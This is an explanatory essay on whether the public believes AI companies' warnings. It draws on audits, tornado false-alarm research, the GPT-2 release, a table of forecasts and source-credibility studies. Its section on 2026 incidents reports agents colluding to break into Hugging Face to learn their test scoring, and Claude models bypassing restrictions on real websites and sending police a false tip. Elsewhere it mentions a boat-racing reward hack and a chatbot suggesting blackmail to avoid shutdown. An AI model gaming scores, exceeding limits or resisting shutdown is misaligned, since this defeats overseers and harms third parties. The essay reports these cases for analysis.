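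A company cannot weaken a legal requirement on its own, as it can a voluntary pledge. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. How much those audits reveal may depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired their own auditors, who routinely reported that pollution was within the limits when it was not. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

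AI audits are harder because no instrument measures the risk of losing control as a probe measures smoke. An auditor may end up checking only whether a company followed its own plan, and a company with an undemanding plan would pass easily. The yearly outside check in Anthropic's RSP has this weakness because it covers procedure, not results. California penalises large developers that break their published safety plans, but Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The RSP remains voluntary, so the law mostly does not cover its more ambitious goals.

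Incident reports describe events, so they depend less on anyone's intentions. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours. The duty also covers companies that never issue warnings, which removes part of the advantage of keeping quiet. But a company still has to notice an incident and recognise it as serious. California also plans to publish only anonymised summaries, so officials may learn which company had the incident while the public does not.

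Without common duties, companies choose what to disclose. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* describes a review of 110 companies, including six that run the largest data centres. Only 37% published principles for responsible AI, and only 16 companies mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation. In March 2026, 2,012 American adults surveyed ranked this among their top three AI issues, along with keeping humans in charge and protecting personal data. Most of the companies reviewed use AI rather than develop frontier models. They were chosen partly for their good record on responsible business, so other companies' reporting may be worse.

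Anthropic took on further legal duties when it listed its shares in November. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in the documents for a share sale, and a listed company has to publish audited accounts and regular reports. If Anthropic told investors about safeguards that did not exist, it could lose a lot of money. This makes specific statements in those documents more credible than the same statements in a blog post.

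Securities law protects investors, so a danger to everyone else matters under it mainly if it could affect the value of the shares. Companies also list every risk they can think of in a share prospectus, because a disclosed risk is harder to sue over, so a frightening paragraph there is weak evidence that the company is alarmed. American courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague statements of good intentions, which they call puffery. A company could be sued for breaking a promise to stop training at a stated threshold, but almost certainly not for saying it hopes the world will have the option to pause.

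## Warnings that failed and warnings that were borne out

People who cannot judge a company's motives can still check whether its earlier warnings came true. Critics of AI companies most often cite GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI held back in 2019. Some of the people who signed that announcement now run Anthropic, so critics say the same people are raising the same false alarm.

### What false alarms do to listeners

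The false-alarm effect is the tendency to believe a source less after it has warned of harm that didn't occur. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory, but much of the real-world evidence comes from tornado warnings. The National Weather Service keeps a count of false alarms, which make up about three in four American tornado warnings.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. This suggests that people had stopped taking shelter, but casualty records do not show how people responded to warnings.

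*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 804 residents of 17 counties, conducted within a month of severe weather. Each ten-percentage-point increase in a county's false-alarm ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds that a resident had taken any protective action. Yet about 65% of residents rated false alarms as very rare, when more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. Conscious tracking of false alarms therefore does not seem to explain why people were less likely to act.

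A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in a survey of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. On average, respondents estimated the share of warnings that were false alarms at 39%, while the true figure for their counties was about 87%. The true figure did not predict whether people had acted on a warning, and those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had protected themselves. Asked about false alarms in general, 58% said that one would make them more likely to heed the next warning, though 44% said it would make them more critical. Most earlier research on hurricanes and floods had also found no effect. A briefing by the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) nevertheless concludes that people respond less over time to hazards with many false alarms, and it recommends openness to preserve trust.

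False alarms therefore probably do some damage, but much less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. The damage may also depend on how people explain the error. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, while 35% described one given without good cause, including a few who mentioned lies. People may forgive a forecaster when a storm changes course, but not an AI company they suspect of making up a danger. In the tornado study, however, people's definitions did not predict whether they took shelter.

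Tornado warnings also differ from AI warnings in ways that limit the comparison. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, so people soon know whether it was right, whereas warnings about AI seldom have an expiry date. Unlike weather forecasters, AI companies make and sell the thing they warn about.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and could continue almost any opening with a page or more of coherent prose. But even on familiar subjects, only about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

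OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth of the full size and withheld the full model, training data and training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with faked or abusive posts, and produce spam and phishing messages.

The phrase "too dangerous to release", which critics and journalists often attribute to OpenAI, does not appear in its announcement of GPT-2. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to gain time for a discussion. It did not say when harm would occur or how likely it was. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some AI researchers thought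 the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt.

In May OpenAI switched to releasing larger versions of GPT-2 in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the policy, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also reported a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples.

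In August two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language modelling, trained a copy of the full GPT-2 model using about $50,000 worth of computing and put it online, as Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe in *OpenGPT-2*. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but nobody had caught any doing so.

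The feared flood of fake text did not come even after OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2. This is the strongest point against the warning, because OpenAI's caution cannot explain why so little happened. Some of the feared uses appeared years later, with much better models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its systems, none of which had reached much of an audience. OpenAI had identified a real kind of misuse, but GPT-2 was too weak for it to matter much.

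Jack Clark, who handled policy at OpenAI in 2019, accepts much of this. In *Import AI 375*, a retrospective, Clark (2024) mocked his younger self as one of several "wild-eyed technologists" who had made very confident claims. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison notes that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. Clark also wrote in the retrospective that he was increasingly at odds with proposals such as licences for AI developers and a worldwide halt to development. Two years later he co-wrote the paper in which Anthropic asked for the option to pause. The change might reflect new evidence, as the paper claims, but it also shows that the GPT-2 episode did not leave him wanting to raise alarms at every opportunity.

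Critics now use GPT-2 to explain what followed. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus points out that Clark and both Amodei siblings signed the 2019 announcement, and says they have repeated the same routine of "scare, hype, release" for seven years. He wrote this in June 2026, when Anthropic put a Mythos model on general sale two months after withholding the first one. In July, Joshua Saxe drew on the same history in a parable about a wizard's wands.

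Marcus is right about the signatures, but a later release does not show that the earlier caution was fake. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Anthropic said in April that it would develop safeguards on a less risky model and then make models like Mythos widely available. Its June release followed that plan, whether or not the safeguards were good enough. The evidence was also better than in 2019. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system who does not work for Anthropic, said that AI-written security reports had been obvious rubbish until about a month earlier, when "the world switched".

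### How much a failed warning should count

Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right 80% of the time, or unreliable, meaning right 20% of the time. The forecaster then makes two separate predictions with deadlines, and both fail.

Out of 1,000 such forecasters, 500 would be reliable, and 20 of those would fail twice (20% of 20%). Of the 500 unreliable ones, 320 would fail twice (80% of 80%). So only 20 of the 340 who fail twice are reliable, and the chance that her forecaster is reliable has fallen from 50% to about 6%. She should now give his next prediction about a 24% chance of coming true, down from 50%.

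When a warning gives a low probability of disaster, one year without a disaster is only weak evidence against it. Suppose one expert says there is a 10% chance of disaster this year and another says 1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. The year passes without a disaster. That outcome had a 90% chance if the first expert was right and 99% if the second was, so the listener's belief in the first estimate falls only from 50% to about 48%. A disaster would have raised it to about 91%.

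If he gives the same warning every year for ten years and nothing happens, her belief in his estimate should fall to about 28%. So sceptics can reasonably hold a long run of unfulfilled warnings against someone, but they can't treat a single one as a refutation.

The Internet Governance Project remarks that humans are still around three years after the 2023 open letter, but this is little evidence against the letter's warning. The letter asked for a pause and did not predict extinction by 2026. Someone who gave AI a 10% chance of ending humanity over 30 years, with the risk spread evenly, would have been about 99% sure that humanity would survive the first three.

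If years without a disaster hardly count against someone who warned of one, they also hardly help listeners find out whether a 10% estimate should have been 1%. A company that wants people to believe its estimates of distant dangers should therefore also make predictions that could soon be proved wrong. It would help to attach probabilities to these predictions. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn on winter weather warnings, telling people the probability of freezing significantly affected whether they followed the advice, but a modest cut in false alarms did not.

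### The forecast record

AI executives have made some predictions with dates. The table includes a few prominent ones, some of them warnings and others closer to boasts.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei: AI may soon be able to help many more people carry out large biological attacks | July 2023 | July 2025 to July 2026 | No publicly known attack; the ability itself is disputed |
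| Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any one human | April 2024 | About the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman: AI agents may join the workforce and materially change what companies produce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Largely right for programming, doubtful elsewhere |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code, then essentially all of it | March 2025 | September 2025, then March 2026 | Missed, though the direction was right |
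| Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Open |
| Clark: a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement | May 2026 | End of 2028 | Open |
| Amodei: a swarm of agents could take over the internet | September 2026 | March to September 2027 | Open |

The jobs forecast attracts the most scorn. The Internet Governance Project says that most people who used to predict extinction now predict the end of all human jobs, and it cites an American unemployment rate of 4.3% against them. Amodei's claim was narrower, covering half of entry-level office jobs over one to five years. The low unemployment rate in June 2026 counts against the one-year end of that range, but the five-year end is more than three years away. Total unemployment is also a poor measure of his claim about entry-level jobs, because firms can stop hiring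 graduates for office work while other employers take on more people. If unemployment is still near 4% in May 2030, he will have been wrong about unemployment, although his use of the word "could" will leave him some room to argue.

Amodei's forecast about code is easier to judge. In October 2025 he said that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. But he had not limited the original prediction to such companies, and Anthropic's own figure for May 2026 was "more than 80%", two months after AI was supposed to be writing essentially all code. He was too early, but anyone who dismissed the prediction as hype was further from the truth.

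The deadline for Amodei's forecast about biological weapons has passed, but the forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted. He told a Senate subcommittee that there was a substantial risk that AI would supply the missing steps in making such weapons. Because this is a claim about what AI can do, the absence of an attack does not refute it, and Anthropic's own tests were inconclusive.

Seven forecasts are too few for a meaningful success rate, and people remember bold predictions better than cautious ones. But the two clear misses were both too early, as was the warning about GPT-2. A listener might reasonably trust the direction AI executives predict more than the dates they give.

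### The incidents of 2026

Some older warnings have proved more accurate. In December 2016, Clark and Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI at the time, described an AI system that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the course. Clark and Amodei warned that more capable systems might also pursue a measure of success in ways their designers had not intended.

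The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks like a much more serious case of the same problem. METR reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test scored them.

Anthropic published its own list of failures on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case a small Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

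These incidents are good evidence that capable AI systems sometimes get around the limits developers set. They are weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, because the damage was small and people regained control. A sceptic can also blame careless testing, but that explanation is not very reassuring, since the companies that tested carelessly are among those that say they take the danger most seriously.

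Clark has written that the things people worry about "keep on happening". He was discussing a study in which language models were sometimes more persuasive than people, one of the fears behind the GPT-2 decision. But the result was mixed, because participants became harder to persuade as the experiment went on. Anyone who lists the fears that came true should also list those that did not, and Clark's retrospective on GPT-2 is a rare example of a company leader doing so.

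Near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret them. In experiments published in 2012, Catherine Tinsley, Robin Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when they saw it as a disaster that did not happen. The Hugging Face break-in can be interpreted either way, and OpenAI encouraged the first interpretation by calling it a "warning shot".

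A company may not benefit when people come to believe in the danger it warned about. The conservatives in the Engagious focus groups took the risk more seriously after hearing about the break-in, but nobody asked whether they now thought better of Altman. They had little reason to think better of him. A weather forecaster gains credit when a predicted storm arrives because she did not cause it. When an AI company's own product causes the harm the company warned about, the warning also shows that the company foresaw it.

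Lawyers could use a company's past warnings to help show that it foresaw an attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A company that discloses a problem can also be blamed for disclosing it late. The Philadelphia police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

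A company that warned about an accident and then caused one may therefore face more anger than one that said nothing. But silence is also risky. Lim and colleagues cite research finding that both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced trust in the National Weather Service. If a serious AI accident happened without any warning, people would ask what the developers had known.

Companies are more likely to get credit if their incidents are rarer or milder than their competitors', or if they report them sooner. Outsiders can hardly make these comparisons yet, because a long list of reported incidents may mean that a company's models behave badly or that it searches thoroughly.

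### When a precaution works

A warning can also look mistaken because people acted on it. Before 2000, programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and would treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent more than $300 billion on repairs, by common estimates. Very little went wrong on 1 January, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax.

The quiet night did not show whether the Y2K warnings were right, because it could have followed from either a false alarm or successful repairs. Countries such as Italy and Russia had prepared much less and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But it does not show that all of it was, because those countries depended less on computers and could use software that others had already fixed.

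The same comparison works for AI. It counts against the warning about GPT-2, because students published a full-size copy without safeguards and no visible harm followed. Anthropic's protections against biological misuse are harder to assess, because the public may never hear about it if they stop someone from making a weapon. Open models that lack such protections will eventually provide a comparison. If they become just as capable and years pass without an attack, Anthropic's fear will look exaggerated. An attack that depended on one of them would suggest that the protections had been worth having.

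Companies can help outsiders judge whether a warning was justified by recording what their precautions caught. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, it gave defenders time to repair flaws such as a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, which outsiders can examine to decide how dangerous it was. OpenAI's nine-month delay in fully releasing GPT-2 left no comparable list of fake articles or phishing messages it prevented.

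## How company leaders compare with other public figures and influencers

Most people who hear a warning about AI will judge it by who is speaking, and few will look up the speaker's past forecasts. Psychologists call this source credibility and usually divide it into expertise (whether the speaker seems to know the subject) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker seems willing to tell the truth about it). The head of an AI company seems expert, but to many people not trustworthy. A retired scientist, a researcher who has just resigned and a popular YouTuber each differ in how expert and trustworthy they seem. All of them have passed on warnings much like Amodei's, so how people responded to them gives some idea of how much of the disbelief is about the companies.

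### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students articles on four disputed questions and varied the source named at the end. One article was about whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Some students saw it attributed to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and others to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In an earlier survey, 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

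Immediately after reading, students had moved towards the article's conclusion in a net 23% of cases when they trusted the supposed source and 7% when they did not. On submarines the figures were 36% and zero, but on the future of cinemas the distrusted source was slightly more persuasive. Students learned the facts about equally well from either kind of source, which suggests that distrust affected their agreement rather than their understanding.

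The main comparison used only 61 students. Because nobody read an article without a name on it, the experiment can't show whether the good names helped or the bad ones hurt. Similarly, an AI warning from Amodei might persuade fewer people than an anonymous one, or just fewer than one from a professor.

Four weeks later the gap had disappeared. Net agreement had fallen to about 12% for the trusted sources and risen to 14% for the distrusted ones, apparently because students no longer connected the argument with its author. Psychologists call this delayed persuasion the sleeper effect, and later experiments have produced it only under fairly narrow conditions. Hovland and Weiss did not expect it when a speaker is so closely tied to a position that people think of him whenever the issue comes up. Musk and Amodei may be tied to AI in that way. Still, someone who vaguely remembers hearing that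 AI could escape human control may have heard it from an executive they didn't believe at the time. That could be one way people come to worry about AI while distrusting the companies, as at least 47% of Quinnipiac's respondents did.

Chanthika Pornpitakpan's review of five decades of research, *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), concluded that credible speakers are generally more persuasive, but that credibility can be a drawback, for example when the audience already agrees. In a 1978 study by Brian Sternthal, Ruby Dholakia and Clark Leavitt, people who already favoured a consumer protection bill supported it more after a moderately credible speaker argued for it than after a highly credible one did. They seem to have felt that the less credible speaker needed their help, and so thought of more arguments themselves.

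### Speakers nobody expected

In a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, a convicted criminal who argued for stronger courts, against his own interest, was about as persuasive as a public official who made the same case, even though he had neither expertise nor a good character. Later researchers have looked for this effect in politics, where it seems to exist but is modest.

Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested whether people find speakers more convincing when they go against their own interests, using the false rumour that President Obama's health reform would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with officials. About 1,700 American adults took part in May 2010. Some read only the rumour, and others also read a correction from medical and pensioners' organisations. For two further groups, Berinsky added a denial from either a Republican senator, who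 had a political reason to let the rumour spread, or a Democratic congressman. Among people who passed two attention checks, 69% rejected the rumour after the Republican's denial and 60% after the Democrat's. That difference could be due to chance, and in the full sample the gap was smaller, at 58% to 54%. But among attentive participants, the Republican's denial was the most effective for both Democrats and Republicans, so people were not simply following their own side.

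Research on climate change provides a clearer result. In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) showed 1,341 people a statement denying climate change and then a correction, which they attributed at random to Republicans, Democrats or climate scientists. Corrections attributed to Republicans were the most effective, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that Republicans take a risk by making such corrections.

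The closest equivalent in AI would be someone listeners expect to dismiss the danger. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, no longer fits, because he has warned so often that another warning surprises nobody. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas fits better. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes him as one of Washington's loudest advocates of beating China in the AI race, yet *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he called the risk "scary as hell" in September 2026. No one has measured whether Cruz changed any minds. By the same reasoning, a sudden warning from the head of Nvidia should persuade more people than another from Amodei.

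### Distrust of executives who warn and executives who don't

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources that US adults trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. Technology companies came fourth when people were asked who should decide how very advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. The institute campaigns for limits on AI and published the 2023 open letter, so the results support its position, but the other polls also show little support for putting companies in charge.

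CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine technology leaders. According to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, 75% did not trust Amodei to act responsibly on AI. The figure was the same for Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, and about 70% for Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Distrust was highest for Alex Karp of Palantir, at 81%, and lowest for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, at 65%.

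Young Americans seem to distrust people who run large technology companies, and what those people say about danger makes little visible difference. Amodei did no better in the survey than Huang, who sells the chips and has little patience for talk of doom, so warning the public doesn't appear to make executives look honest. He also didn't do much worse than Pichai, which suggests that people don't especially resent executives who warn about AI while building it. However, some respondents had probably barely heard of Amodei, and people may answer "no" by default about a chief executive they don't know. The survey also took place before his September essay.

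### Musk

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter that asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he announced xAI to the public in July. A suspicious reader could conclude that he wanted the leading developers to wait while he caught up, and a six-month pause would have suited a newcomer with no model to sell. But he had been warning about AI for years before he registered the company, and a longer pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would eventually have held back xAI too.

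Between 23 March and 3 April 2026, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 US adults open questions about AI, recorded their spoken answers, then transcribed and sorted them. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports that a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risks of AI, though its written summary gives no percentage. Several respondents mentioned the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. A significant minority thought Musk's intelligence and record made him better placed than most people to handle the danger.

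The wording of the question highlighted that contradiction. Slingshot quoted Musk calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked respondents whether they trusted him to manage the risks. He made the remarks in 2017 and 2018, at least five years before he founded xAI, but the question did not include the dates. If Slingshot asked its questions in the order it reports them, respondents had also recently heard that Musk's chatbot Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and more than 23,000 of children. Respondents could believe the warnings and still not trust Musk to manage the risks. Many apparently did, since Slingshot says that the warnings "landed with many respondents".

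Musk is also an unusual messenger because so many people already have strong feelings about him. When Slingshot asked people about his ownership of Grok, their answers depended more on their opinion of him than on the product. Someone who dislikes Musk for his politics may reject his warning without thinking about AI companies at all, so the results for Musk are a poor guide to how people would receive the same words from Amodei.

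Most respondents in Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026) didn't know enough about AI companies to tell them apart. Anthropic was a partial exception. Slingshot told people about the company's refusal over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and about the blacklisting that followed. When asked about AI in war, some praised Anthropic, and Slingshot says this praise crossed party lines. However, the three admiring quotations in the poll all come from Democrats, and few Americans would object to a company described as refusing to spy on them.

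An earlier, more general question about AI companies provides better evidence. It did not mention the refusal, but several people still praised Anthropic's position on military use and surveillance. A 62-year-old woman in Ohio said the position had made her more positive about Anthropic than about any other AI company. These people credited the company for a costly act. In Slingshot's published summaries, nobody credits it for warning about AI.

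### Speaking after leaving

People who resign from an AI company keep their inside knowledge and lose at least some of their motive to promote the company. Several had resigned and tried to warn the public before September 2026. The table's view counts come from Lichtenberg, except Coxon's, which comes from Axios.

| Who left | When | What they said about it | Views on X | What they did next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
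| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | May 2023 | He wanted to speak freely about the risks | Not given | Retired from industry; shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | May 2024 | Little in public, after disputes over safety | Not given | Co-founded another AI company |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million | Joined Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in two days | Talked of studying poetry |
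| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | About 142 million in a day and a half | Said he was leaving the industry |

Hinton has the best credentials of the five. His research helped make modern AI possible, and when he left Google he said he had been wrong to think that general AI was decades away. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He gave up relatively little by leaving, since he was 75 and had sold a company to Google ten years earlier. But he told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, which few scientists would benefit from saying.

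Coxon had far less standing than Hinton. He was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for four months, after a longer period at OpenAI. If expertise made warnings spread, Hinton's should have spread much further. But Coxon's main claim did not require great expertise, because it was about what his colleagues believe, and a junior employee is well placed to report that. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

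Anyone who trusts the former Anthropic researcher's testimony has reason to reject the theory that the companies' warnings are advertising, but also to conclude that neither company is acting responsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake.

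### Why Coxon's warning spread

Coxon's post got roughly 23 times as many views as Leike's and more than 100 times as many as Sharma's. What he gave up by resigning doesn't explain this difference very well. He told Axios that he had resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). That is a good reason to believe he meant what he wrote, but the post already had more than 115 million views by the time Axios published the story. Readers knew he had given up a job, but most of them could not yet have known about the shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million when he left OpenAI in 2024, also got far less attention.

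Lichtenberg prefers an explanation based on timing. When Hinton resigned, ChatGPT was five months old and there was not yet a public backlash against AI. Public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, as Sharma was leaving, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby. Local opponents had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. In Lichtenberg's account, this anger widened the Overton window, the range of opinions politicians can safely express, until it included warnings of human extinction.

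The timing fits, but electricity bills are unlikely to have made people more receptive to a warning about superintelligence. The summer's accidents seem more relevant. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and PBS reports that this had raised concerns about models going rogue. Hinton and Leike had no comparable incident to point to. The break-in at Hugging Face had also swayed the Engagious focus groups.

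Coxon's colleagues also supported him in public while they still worked at Anthropic. Besides Hubinger, the safety researchers Samuel Marks and Joe Benton endorsed his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Their support made the story harder to dismiss as one unhappy employee's opinion, but the four are not independent witnesses, because they come from the same company and have similar training and friends.

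The wording must have helped as well. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical, but Leike complained about a company's safety culture, while Coxon told readers they might die by 2030.

Luck may account for much of the rest. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, so each repetition encourages more. A cascade can begin because a few popular accounts happened to share a post at the right moment, and it can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. The 142 million views, which can include repeat views by the same person, are therefore no evidence that Coxon was right, or even that most readers believed him.

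There are too few resignations to compare for anyone to separate these causes. The summer's incidents and the support from inside Anthropic probably did more to spread the warning than Coxon's lost shares did, but the shares matter more to a listener deciding whether to believe him.

He was independent, but a reporter at Fortune (2026) still called the post another doomsday message that left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Psychologists would expect any frightening message that offers no remedy to have this effect, whoever sends it.

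### Paying creators to talk about AI

Most people will never read a researcher's resignation post in full, but many watch videos by presenters they have followed for years. Groups that campaign on AI safety have begun to pay for access to those audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen experienced creators. During the programme, 60% of what they published had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

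ControlAI, the group that complained about Anthropic's vague wording in June, sponsors videos directly. Its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million and an episode of the popular science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. Sponsorship gave ControlAI a much larger audience, along with whatever trust those viewers had in the presenter.

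Opponents of AI safety campaigners have financial backing too. Political groups backed by Meta and technology investors call the campaigners "doomers" and accuse them of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. In November 2025, Build American AI, a non-profit linked to the industry-funded group Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI policy. Sacks, who now has his own political fund, blames the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". AI companies also pay creators to promote their products, which is ordinary advertising but gives those creators a reason not to offend the companies.

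Viewers can find out about some of these payments more easily than others. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotions, and *SciShow*'s episode was openly sponsored. American consumer law requires people to disclose when a company has paid them to endorse a product, but a video arguing that AI is dangerous doesn't sell anything, so it is less clear what the law requires. Election rules generally don't require creators to tell viewers that a political campaign paid for a post. A fellowship is even harder to spot, because it supports a creator for weeks and may not be tied to any one video.

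A 2020 meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and colleagues found that telling people content is sponsored makes them more likely to recognise it as persuasion and somewhat less favourable to the brand. Creators who disclose that they are paid to discuss AI danger therefore risk some of the suspicion that companies face. Critics can also connect them to Anthropic, because Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most important donors, were early investors in the company.

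The suspicion is weaker in one important respect. ControlAI wants an international ban on superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic's most ambitious work, so its sponsorship makes little sense as advertising for Claude. Kokotajlo worries instead that many people in AI safety are too friendly with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them. Payment does make a creator's warning less informative, because a sponsored presenter might cover the danger whether or not he found it convincing. Hank Green, *SciShow*'s best-known host, said that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us" but wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions.

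Creators also have a commercial motive, even without a sponsor, because frightening videos attract viewers. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. An executive who exaggerated like that would at least risk frightening customers and regulators.

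### Celebrities with private jets

Climate campaigning has relied on famous people for much longer, and it shows that someone can draw attention to a cause without being credible on it. Leonardo DiCaprio, who is not a climate scientist, spoke about climate change in his Oscar acceptance speech in February 2016. Tweets about the subject rose by 636% that day, according to a study by Eric Leas and colleagues, and related Google searches also rose sharply. Three months later, newspapers reported that he had flown by private jet from Cannes to New York and back to collect an environmental award.

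Bill Gates is closer to the AI executives, since he is a billionaire technologist who claims some expertise. The researcher Stefan Gössling estimated from public posts and news reports that Gates took 59 flights in 2017, mostly by private jet, and that these emitted about 1,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In his 2021 book on climate change, Gates called himself "an imperfect messenger" and acknowledged his big houses and private planes. He still faced criticism despite this openness. If people judge him as they judged the climate researcher with the high energy bill, his flights hurt his credibility much more than they hurt support for his policies.

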